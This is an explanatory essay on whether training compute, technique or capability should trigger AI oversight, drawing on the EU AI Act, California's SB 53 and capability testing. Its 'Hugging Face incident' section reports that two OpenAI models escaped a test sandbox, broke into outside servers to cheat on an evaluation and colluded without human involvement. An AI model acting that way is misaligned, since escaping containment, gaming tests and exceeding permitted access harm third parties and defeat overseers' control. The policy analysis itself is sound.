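# Is model complexity a good proxy for risk in AI oversight rules?

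## How oversight rules decide which systems to watch

AI oversight rules are laws and government policies that place extra duties on the people who build or use certain computer systems. These duties include notifying a regulator, testing a system before release, documenting how it works and having a person check its decisions. No authority could enforce them for all software, so every rule needs a trigger, which is the criterion for which systems must meet them.

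Many oversight rules select systems by how advanced they are. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than a set amount of computation, and the Act's other duties apply only to software that fits a definition of AI. In December 2026, three bills in the United States, one of them still a discussion draft, proposed regulating frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up evaluations of advanced AI and would let the government block dangerous models.

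Robodebt, an Australian programme for recovering welfare overpayments, relied on a single division that spread a person's income evenly over a period. The government used it to unlawfully assert at least A$1.763 billion in debts against about 433,000 people, as Justice Beach (2026) recorded when approving compensation in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. A regulator looking for large models, or for software that learns, would have missed the scheme. It is harder to say whether complexity is a poor warning sign in general, because many of those who favour it as a test are concerned about other dangers.

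### Why a rule needs a trigger

Developers pay for the tests and paperwork that oversight requires, and regulators pay for staff who can interpret the results. *Are We Regulating the Right Digital Systems?* (Bello y Villarino, Weatherall and colleagues, 2025), a study of government software in the Australian state of New South Wales, describes policymakers as trying both to let agencies and firms adopt new technology and to keep that technology from harming people. Rules therefore cover only some systems, because fully reviewing every program that touches data would defeat the first aim and reviewing none would defeat the second.

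Regulators in other fields also use thresholds, often plain numbers, to decide what needs closer scrutiny. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) collects several precedents. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform must assess the systemic risks it creates once it has 45 million monthly users in the Union. The US Environmental Protection Agency starts an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and studies it more thoroughly only if it does. EU data protection law requires organisations that process personal data "on a large scale" to carry out an impact assessment, a structured review of whom a system could harm and how badly, before the system goes into use. Most member states define "large" by the number of people whose data the organisation handles.

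None of these numbers is the harm itself. A platform with 44 million users is hardly safer than one with 46 million. Each number is a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for something hard to measure, and the hard thing is risk:

risk = likelihood of harm × severity of the harm to each person × number of people affected

If a regulator had reliable values for the likelihood of harm, its severity and the number of people affected, it could rank every system by the product of the three and start with the highest. Before a system is in use, though, the likelihood is a guess, the severity depends on what users will do with the system, and the number of people affected may come only from a sales forecast.

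### What makes a trigger good

A trigger can miss a harmful system or raise a false alarm by catching a harmless one. Lawyers call a rule that misses harmful systems under-inclusive and one that catches harmless systems over-inclusive. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, ties both errors to general principles of law. On his account, a rule with many misses is ineffective, and a rule with many false alarms is disproportionate, since EU law forbids the Union to do more than its objectives require. One bad definition can produce both errors. A law covering every machine able to achieve its goals would catch a game-playing program that needs no regulator, but leave out a self-driving car that fails to achieve its goal because it cannot reliably recognise pedestrians.

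Bello y Villarino and colleagues provide data for counting both errors in a real set of systems. They classified 163 automated systems that New South Wales state agencies were using or developing in early 2024. In three separate exercises, they assessed whether each system was high-risk under the EU's AI Act, whether it showed any of the six signs of elevated risk in the state's own AI framework, and whether it counted as AI under the EU definition. For 113 systems, the answers on the state's signs of risk and the definition of AI were both clear.

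| | Counts as AI | Does not count as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Elevated risk | 20 | 29 (misses) |
| No elevated risk | 30 (false alarms) | 34 |

Asking only whether a system involves AI would have flagged 41% of the riskier systems and 47% of the others, which is no better than picking at random. The false alarms matter less in practice, because the state's framework requires its self-assessment only when a system both involves AI and shows a sign of elevated risk. The second condition excludes the 30 lower-risk systems that involve AI, but the framework still misses the 29 riskier systems that don't.

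"Elevated risk" is one researcher's judgement about what could go wrong, based mostly on short written descriptions. When a second researcher rated 34 of the systems, the two agreed on 18. The study did not examine whether any of the 29 systems had hurt anyone. All the systems came from state administration, so the count is little evidence of how well complexity would sort frontier models by risk.

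Regulators have limited time and cannot count on honest informants, so a trigger must work early as well as produce few misses and few false alarms. To influence how a company builds or releases a model, a regulator needs to know before the release, and preferably before the training, whether to watch it. For this reason, Heim and Koessler rule out the number of users as a first filter, at least before deployment. That number shows how far a model reaches, but it becomes available late. Companies need an early answer too. European courts insist on legal certainty and American courts strike down vague statutes, and Schuett concludes from both that people must be able to tell clearly whether a definition covers their case.

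The trigger for oversight should be hard to game. If a rule depends on one test score, a developer might escape it by holding down that score without making the model much less capable. Heim and Koessler consider training compute harder to manipulate because using less of it generally produces a weaker model, although *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) examines gaps that lawyers could exploit in compute rules too. People can also game a trigger without technical skill. In New South Wales, the officials who want a system also decide whether it counts as AI, and if they decide it does, they face extra work and possibly outside scrutiny.

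Finally, the trigger should be easy to apply, using information that people already have. Schuett's example of failing this requirement is the Turing test, which a machine passes if its conversation is indistinguishable from a person's. A court could not run that test in every case that depended on whether something was AI.

The easiest measures to take tend to track risk loosely, while those that track it closely are slow and expensive. Heim and Koessler propose matching how demanding a duty is to how well the measure that triggers it tracks risk. A crude measure may justify a notification or a closer look, but only a better one should decide which costly safeguards a developer must adopt. False alarms then place little burden on developers, but a risky system that the first measure misses never reaches the second.

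### Technique, training compute and capability

People who call one system more complex than another may mean any of three things.

When oversight rules refer to complexity, they may mean the technique a system uses. The simplest is a rule-based system, which applies rules written entirely by people and learns nothing from data. The New South Wales registry of births uses one to check parents' submissions, and it can register a birth automatically if the submission passes every rule. A statistical formula also uses data. For an ordinary credit score, analysts choose factors such as income and missed payments, then use the records of past borrowers to work out how many points each factor deserves. The finished formula may fit on a page. In machine learning, software derives its own decision rule from data, as a spam filter does from emails that users have marked as junk, and the rule can be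 too intricate for anyone to write out. Any of these techniques can drive an automated decision system, which is any software, simple or complex, that makes or shapes a decision about a person. The border between a statistical formula and machine learning is not sharp, which matters for a law such as the EU's that depends on whether software "infers" its outputs.

Complexity may also mean training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip designed for AI work, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOPs in a week. At that speed, a single chip would need about a thousand years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25. A rule-based system uses no training compute, however many people it judges, because it isn't trained.

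The third meaning is capability, or what a model can do, such as write working software or find and exploit a security flaw. Capability has no natural unit, so testers set tasks and count successes. The tasks go out of date as models improve.

The three often move together in frontier models, but they can vary independently. A spam filter learns from data, but it needs little training and does only one job. Van der Geest (2025), in *Bigger Might Not Be Better*, cites R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as evidence that clever design can match the performance of much larger models with significantly less compute. None of the three determines what a system is used for, either. Schuett, who sorts the sources of AI risk into how a system is made, what it can do and what people use it for, points out that an industrial robot and a vending machine can both move physical objects, but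 nobody would regulate them alike.

### Which harm the rule should prevent

Some harm comes through many individual decisions. Software that wrongly denies one person a benefit, a school place or a loan repeats the mistake for everyone in the same position. Each loss is limited and has a known victim, but the total is large because there are many decisions. Other harm is rare and catastrophic. A very capable model might help someone carry out a large cyberattack, or might pursue objectives its developers never intended, and one such event could affect a whole society.

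A likely harm and an unlikely one can carry the same risk when risk is measured as expected loss. A billing system that is certain to overcharge 100,000 people by $1,000 each has an expected loss of $100 million. So does a model with one chance in 10,000 of causing an accident that costs 100 million people $10,000 each. But a regulator would look for these risks in different ways. A pilot or a sample of case files would expose the billing error, and the best early clue to it is that the software sends people bills. There are no case files for an accident that hasn't happened, so the regulator has to estimate its likelihood from what the model can do, or from something that correlates with what it can do, such as the scale of its training.

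Much of the disagreement over what should trigger oversight comes from the different harms writers have in mind. Heim and Koessler write about "large-scale societal harm" from general-purpose models. Van der Geest writes about policing, welfare, immigration, education and employment, where simple systems were shaping decisions long before large models appeared, and argues that compute thresholds stem in large part from a preoccupation with speculative existential threats. They differ less on policy. Heim and Koessler want separate rules, tied to the use of a system, for bias in education, hiring and public services, and say that most requirements in a full body of AI law should not depend on compute. Van der Geest would keep compute as one input among several.

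The same product can also cause both harms. A more capable model will probably have more users, who will rely on it more heavily, so a bias in its answers will reach more people. Heim and Koessler count this as a further reason to watch large models, though it doesn't apply to a small program that an agency uses on everyone in its records.

There are four main positions on what the trigger should be:

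- Filter by compute: regulators should look first at the models whose training took the most computation, because that number is available early and is hard to fake.
- Filter by capability: the heaviest duties should fall on models that can do dangerous things, or that their developers expect to be able to do them, whatever the training took.
- Confine AI law to systems that learn or infer: such systems are harder to predict and explain than ordinary software, and other law can deal with rules that people wrote by hand.
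- Regulate by effect: the duties should depend on what a decision does to the people it concerns, whatever technique produced it.

A government can adopt more than one type of threshold. Heim and Koessler would apply a compute threshold first, then check the models that cross it against a capability threshold.

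## Training compute as a first filter

The argument for a compute threshold, which triggers oversight at a set amount of training compute, starts from what AI researchers call scaling laws. When developers train models of similar design with more compute, the models' error in predicting unseen text, known as loss, falls along a fairly predictable curve. Models with lower loss also tend to do better at practical tasks. Heim and Koessler expect more capable models to be riskier because they will be used more widely and because skills such as hacking help attackers as well as defenders.

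Compute predicts loss well, but loss predicts particular skills less well, and a skill becomes dangerous only if someone misuses the model or loses control of it. Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for the risk of large-scale harm, but they still think regulators should start with it.

### The case for counting computation

Timing is a large part of the case for using training compute as a first filter. A developer must decide how many chips to use, and for how long, before it begins a large training run, so it can estimate the total compute in advance. A regulator that learns of a run at the planning stage has time to ask what the developer will test and how it will protect the model from theft.

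Outsiders can, at least in principle, check how much compute a developer used for training. A company that rents out chips knows how many a customer used and for how long, and it could confirm the total without seeing the customer's code or data. Large training runs are also expensive, so a high compute threshold spares small developers, such as university groups that can't afford those runs, without a special exemption.

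Heim and Koessler want the threshold to serve as an "initial filter" that lets regulators see which models might cause large-scale harm and makes companies invest in understanding the risks of those models. They would base most decisions about safeguards on better measures than compute, but they would let a regulator require some safeguards as a precaution once a model crosses the threshold, provided that the developer can drop them if tests show they are unnecessary.

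The Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation, takes much the same position in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025). Heim co-wrote that paper, so it is not an independent second opinion. Heim and Koessler leave harms such as bias to separate rules.

### How to count

For an ordinary language model, anyone who knows two numbers can estimate the training compute:

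training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Tokens are the pieces of text it learns from, typically short words or parts of longer ones. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. The computer uses two to process the token, multiplying the parameter by a value and adding the result to a running total. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

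A model with 200 billion parameters (2 × 10^11) trained on 10 trillion tokens (10^13) has a training compute of 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is just above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and well below California's of 10^26. The table applies the same formula to this example and to figures that developers have published for three real models.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Above 10^25? |
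|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 1.75 × 10^11 | 3 × 10^11 | 3.2 × 10^23 | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, 2024) | 3.7 × 10^10 | 1.48 × 10^13 | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Worked example | 2 × 10^11 | 10^13 | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 4.05 × 10^11 | 1.56 × 10^13 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token, and only those count in the calculation of training compute. DeepSeek built R1, van der Geest's example of clever design, on V3. Training V3 took about a third of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

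A second method estimates training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran. At the speed Heim and Koessler give for the A100, the worked example would take about 63,000 chip-weeks, or some 6,300 chips running at full speed for ten weeks. Real training runs use only part of a chip's top speed, so the developer would need more chips or more time. The owner of the chips can check this calculation without knowing anything about the model.

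Heim and Koessler acknowledge that there is no standard method for counting training compute, but they don't think the details matter much. When they wrote in 2024, the compute used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 50% difference between two counting methods equals less than four months of growth.

Heim and Koessler consider it more important to settle which stages of training to count. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text, a stage called pre-training. They then refine it using methods such as fine-tuning, which trains it on further examples, or reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because the scaling laws describe that stage and because many companies may later fine-tune the same model, which would mean measuring its compute again each time. They also found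 that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total compute, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of.

Their own figures suggest a problem with this, since they cite estimates that refinements after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training and a fivefold gain would perform like one with 10^26, yet its compute count might barely change. Developers have also put far more computation into reinforcement learning since 2024, which weakens the argument that the later stages are too small to matter. Lawmakers in Europe and California chose the wider count. A recital to the EU's AI Act, which guides how courts read it, includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. California's law includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to an existing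 model. The wider count gives a fuller picture of a model but is harder for developers to predict before training starts.

### The thresholds in law

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer can argue that its model poses no such risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

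In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required companies to notify the federal government of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and to share the results of safety tests. It set a lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, because a small model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

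California adopted the higher number that September in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53. The California Department of Technology's web page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* defines a "frontier model" as one trained using more than 10^26 operations. A developer of such a model counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Developers that cross only the compute threshold must produce a shorter transparency report, according to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly. The analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and notes that the bill sets no particular standard for managing them.

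Heim and Koessler expect a compute threshold to spare small companies because large training runs are expensive, but a small company with enough funding could still afford one. California's revenue test places fewer requirements on that company than on an established one with the same model.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment on putting California's SB 53 into practice, describes the New York and Illinois laws as inspired by SB 53. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, finds that all three laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends that choice, arguing that the technology changes too fast for more prescriptive rules. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses California's 10^26 threshold and $500 million revenue test, but it gives companies 72 hours to report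 an incident, while California generally gives 15 days.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, leaves the training compute threshold for its safety duties to a government decree, which sets it at 10^26 floating-point operations. Whether a foreign company must appoint a representative in the country depends on separate tests of revenue and user numbers.

The American state laws therefore attach fairly light duties to a crude measure, as Heim and Koessler recommend. The EU imposes heavier duties at a tenth of the compute, but the measures a developer must take depend on its own tests and risk assessments.

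California also requires its Department of Technology to advise the legislature, by January 2027 and every year after, on whether to update the definitions. The department must consider whether a developer could tell before training that the law will cover its model, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does well on all three, so the department may favour changing the compute threshold over adopting a different kind of test.

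### More capability from less computation

Heim and Koessler's point that less compute generally means a weaker model holds for a *given* design and training method, but developers keep improving both. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that such improvements make training about six times more efficient each year. The compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability would then fall as follows:

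compute needed after *t* years = compute needed today ÷ 6^*t*

If the training compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, it falls tenfold in a little over 15 months (6^*t* = 10 gives *t* ≈ 1.29 years). A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 by then. About 14 months passed between the signing of SB 53 and early December 2026. If the estimate held throughout, a model that would have needed 10^26 FLOP at the signing needed only about 1.2 × 10^25 by the end. The result depends heavily on the yearly gain. If efficiency only tripled each year, a tenfold fall would take about 25 months.

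Heim and Koessler expected efficiency gains to weaken the link between a fixed threshold and risk, but thought this might happen gradually. They discuss effective compute, which adjusts the raw count for better methods. If efficiency improved sixfold in a year, a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would count as 3 × 10^26 by the previous year's standards. Regulators like the raw count largely because it leaves so little to dispute. Effective compute should track capability better, but someone has to estimate the adjustment, and a developer could dispute that estimate.

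The count also leaves out inference compute, the computation a model uses while it works. Many models do better on hard problems if they can generate more intermediate reasoning or make more attempts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on a hacking exercise that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, and none succeeded with a limit below 30 million tokens. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* concludes that larger token budgets reveal both greater capability and faster progress.

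The training compute of those models was the same whether the inference budget was large or small. A law could try to count inference compute as well, but that depends on how much each user is willing to spend, which nobody knows before release. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* identifies four ways to get more capability than the training count suggests: unusually heavy inference, fine-tuning, reusing an existing model, and expanding one.

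This objection is more serious if a regulator uses compute to decide how dangerous a model is than if it uses compute to decide which models to test. Extra inference compute won't turn GPT-3 into an expert hacker, so a training-compute threshold can still exclude many weak models, though it risks excluding strong ones too.

### Frontier models below 10^26

Until December 2026, outsiders had little way of knowing whether that was happening, because the leading laboratories usually keep their training compute secret. On 4 December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP in training, including some that had advanced the frontier, and that some had used far less. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported his statement in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic's chief science officer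 gave the same figure that day in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a post mainly about using pretraining loss to set limits on AI development.

California wants its definition to cover models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", so by its own standard the definition fails when it leaves out these models. Anthropic doesn't necessarily escape the law, because a developer that trains even one model above the compute threshold is a frontier developer. But the duties that apply only to frontier models would not cover its models below the threshold.

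The disclosure also weakens the claim that outsiders can verify compute. McCandlish said that people outside Anthropic had generally overestimated how much it used. Chip owners could have corrected these estimates, but nobody had required them to. A developer that stays below a reporting threshold doesn't have to prove it, so a regulator may learn nothing about the models for which the compute count is most misleading.

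McCandlish still called compute an important foundation for AI research. A laboratory may use a great deal of it on experiments that aren't counted in any single model's training compute. He argued that regulators should also look at what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research. He expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the work of improving algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much.

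Anthropic described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. He could not see their figures, but the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do, so a larger share of its models would fall between the two thresholds.

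A federal bill that Anthropic drafted also uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In an October 2026 post, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that some of the bill's ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage startups (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November he added that the threshold was about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models. He argued that rich laboratories could absorb compliance costs more easily than small rivals (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

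Anthropic published its figures four days later, and they weaken the first part of this argument. If some frontier models used less than 10^26 FLOP, a 10^25 threshold is less than ten times below them. Leading models from other companies may well use 10^27, but a threshold between 10^26 and 10^27 would miss the more efficient frontier models.

The point about startups is harder to dismiss. At the A100 speed that Heim and Koessler give, and an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, 10^25 FLOP costs about $18 million if the chips run at full speed and about $44 million at 40% of it. Few new companies can spend that on one training run. The price falls as chips improve, though, and Heim and Koessler mention this as a reason to raise thresholds over time. Otherwise, rules written for a handful of large developers would cover more and more developers with modest resources.

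Better algorithms, by contrast, are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let those same developers build models that once needed much more compute. Whether to raise or lower it depends on what the regulator is worried about. If a certain level of capability is dangerous whoever has it, the threshold has to fall as efficiency rises. At the estimated sixfold annual gain in efficiency, cutting it from 10^26 to 10^25 offsets only about 15 months of progress. If the regulator wants to watch the few most advanced developers, whose models may create new risks, it can raise the threshold as their training runs grow and leave older capabilities to other rules.

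A revenue test like California's would address much of Sacks's objection, but it would also lighten the duties of a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply. How much work the threshold requires of companies matters at least as much. If duties should match the quality of the measure, as Heim and Koessler propose, a 10^25 threshold is easy to defend if it triggers only a short notification, but much harder if it triggers months of outside testing.

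### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The models were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on an internal evaluation, and OpenAI staff later said the two had worked together without human involvement (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July and called it an "unprecedented cyber incident".

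The models did this during testing, before any public release, so oversight triggered by user numbers or a product launch would have come too late. The incident therefore supports the argument that oversight should begin during development, which a compute threshold makes possible and which is its main advantage. However, California's law, which was built around such a threshold, did not cover the incident.

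McCandlish says the incident fell outside the law because the law relies on a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. The state, however, said the break-in didn't meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, as Pho (2026) wrote in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. That threshold is based on harm, not computation. Developers must report a loss of control over a frontier model if it causes death or bodily injury, and a break-in on a company's servers doesn't ordinarily injure anyone. The Act also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

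Both explanations can be true, because the duty to report applies only if the model is a frontier model and the event counts as a critical safety incident. McCandlish's explanation is hard to check while laboratories keep their compute figures secret, and he said that Anthropic doesn't know how much compute other developers use. The state's explanation doesn't depend on those figures, so OpenAI would probably still have had no duty to report if California had set the threshold at 10^25 and changed nothing else. If McCandlish is right about the models, broadening the definition of an incident wouldn't have been enough by itself to require a report either.

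The criticism from Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, has the same problem. He says Governor Gavin Newsom should have accepted his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have imposed more duties on developers, but it also used a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, and added a minimum training cost of $100 million. If the OpenAI models fell below SB 53's compute threshold, they would have fallen below SB 1047's too.

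OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, asked California in August 2026 to strengthen it. The company wanted the law to require developers to monitor for serious incidents while training and evaluating new models, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI said that its new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, the chief executive of another technology company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that competitors might lack the resources to absorb such costs. Sacks makes the same complaint about Anthropic's bill, and in both cases a leading laboratory is asking for rules that its smaller rivals would find harder to follow. That is a reason to examine who pays for each duty, but it doesn't make the duties unnecessary, because the break-in had already shown that a model can do damage before its release.

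In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The recommendations followed on 18 November and include state standards for all AI companies, independent testing both during training and after release, wider incident reporting and a power to order an emergency shutdown, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Wider reporting would address the gap the state identified. Standards for every AI company would make the compute threshold less important, but the state would have to decide how much to require of companies whose models pose little danger.

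California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November without waiting for a new law. He alleged that the company had misled the public and had knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He called its conduct a public nuisance and asked the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Bonta said the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security practices, according to Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. OpenAI replied that it was being singled out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and that it has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since July.

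Public nuisance law has no compute threshold, so Bonta doesn't have to prove how many operations went into training the models. But the state sued four months after the break-in, whereas a compute threshold is meant to give regulators a reason to look before anything goes wrong.

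## Thresholds based on what a model can do

A capability threshold triggers oversight when a model can do something dangerous, or when its developer expects that it will be able to. The danger that a model will break into a hospital's computers, for example, depends on whether it can find flaws in software, not on how much its training cost. A capability threshold therefore relies on evidence such as hacking tests. Such a test might have shown that OpenAI's models were able to break into Hugging Face, which a count of training operations could not have shown.

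Compute affects risk mainly by making models more capable, and better algorithms keep changing how capable a model trained with a given amount of compute can be. Regulators don't have to revise a capability threshold each time algorithms improve. A threshold such as "can take over a company's network without human help" describes much the same danger whether training the model took 10^26 operations or 10^24.

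Two models with similar training can also differ in the ability that worries a regulator. In October 2026 the Chinese laboratory Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. The company planned to publish the model's weights, the numbers needed to run or modify it, and wanted to limit misuse. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives results from Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. The released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3.

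Leaving out some of the training text probably changes a compute count very little, so a compute threshold would treat the two versions of K3.1 Pro alike. A capability threshold at 85% would cover only one of them, which gives developers a reason to leave out such text. But the version it doesn't cover still solves four tasks in five, and people who download the weights can try to train the missing skills back in. Whether a capability threshold covers both versions depends on where the regulator sets it.

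### From a dangerous ability to a duty

Large AI developers already use capability thresholds in their own safety policies. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, describes how they begin with threat modelling, in which specialists work out how someone could cause severe harm and what help that person would need. Developers use this work to name a specific ability. For example, several worry about a model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use biological or chemical weapons.

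The developer then chooses tests for that ability. The Forum describes three common kinds, and those that more closely resemble the real threat cost more.

| Assessment | What the testers do | What would suggest low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Relative capability | Compare the model's scores on standard tests with those of an earlier model | It scores consistently below a model that the developer judged safe enough |
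| Bottleneck | Test a skill that experts think most attackers lack, such as laboratory technique | The model can't supply the skill |
| Threat simulation | Ask novices to carry out a simulation of the main steps, some with the model and some without | The model doesn't raise their success rate |

The threshold also needs a level, which can't be determined from the tests alone. Suppose that 2 of 20 novices complete a simulated task without the model and 6 of 20 complete it with the model. The success rate has tripled, but someone still has to decide whether tripling counts as "significantly helping". The result could also be luck. If the model made no difference, at least six of the eight successes would still fall in the group with the model about 12% of the time. A larger trial would reduce that doubt but take more time and volunteers.

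Finally, the developer attaches duties to the threshold. Some company policies list the safeguards a model must have once it reaches the threshold. Others call for a second assessment, with the safeguards in place, to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A law could take either approach.

Anthropic's policy shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. One of its thresholds concerns a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research by AI systems. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined internal company data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a METR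 researcher commenting on her colleagues' work, thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

Outsiders can't check either judgement properly. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR thought much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings. Anthropic also decides whether its own threshold applies, much as officials in New South Wales decide whether their own systems count as AI. A legal threshold would need someone else with access to the evidence to make that decision.

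### The EU's exception for models below the compute line

The EU's AI Act uses compute to presume systemic risk, but it defines the underlying concern as "high-impact capabilities". The European Commission can designate a model below the compute line if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with systemic risk. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it must consider:

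- **How the developer made the model:** the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute or an indication of it, such as cost, time or energy use.
- **What goes in and comes out:** whether the model handles text, images or several kinds of data, including special kinds such as biological sequences.
- **What the model can do:** its results on benchmarks and evaluations, including how many tasks it can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use.
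- **How far it reaches:** its number of registered end users and its impact on the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once the model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the Union.

The annex lets the Commission respond to a capable model that was trained with too little compute to meet a compute threshold. It doesn't set a minimum level of capability, though, or fix how much weight each criterion carries. A developer can therefore calculate before training how many operations it will use, but not whether the Commission will designate its model. A developer that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months.

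The Act also measures high-impact capabilities against the most advanced models at the time. As those models improve, an older model can fall below the standard even though it is still just as able to help an attacker. A threshold tied to a specific ability wouldn't have this problem, but hundreds of models might eventually meet it.

### Pretraining loss and capability scores

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress. Pretraining loss is a model's prediction error before reinforcement learning and other later stages of training. As Kaplan describes the proposal, laboratories would each adopt limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

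For a regulator, loss is an appealing compromise between compute and capability. Developers already measure it, and it falls with better algorithms as well as with more chips. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that loss has stayed useful for measuring progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. It can also show sudden changes. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to these data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast.

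Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in reply. He calls loss an excellent research tool but thinks it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. His main evidence comes from OpenAI's own models, which he compared using an internal Anthropic capability index. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
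|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

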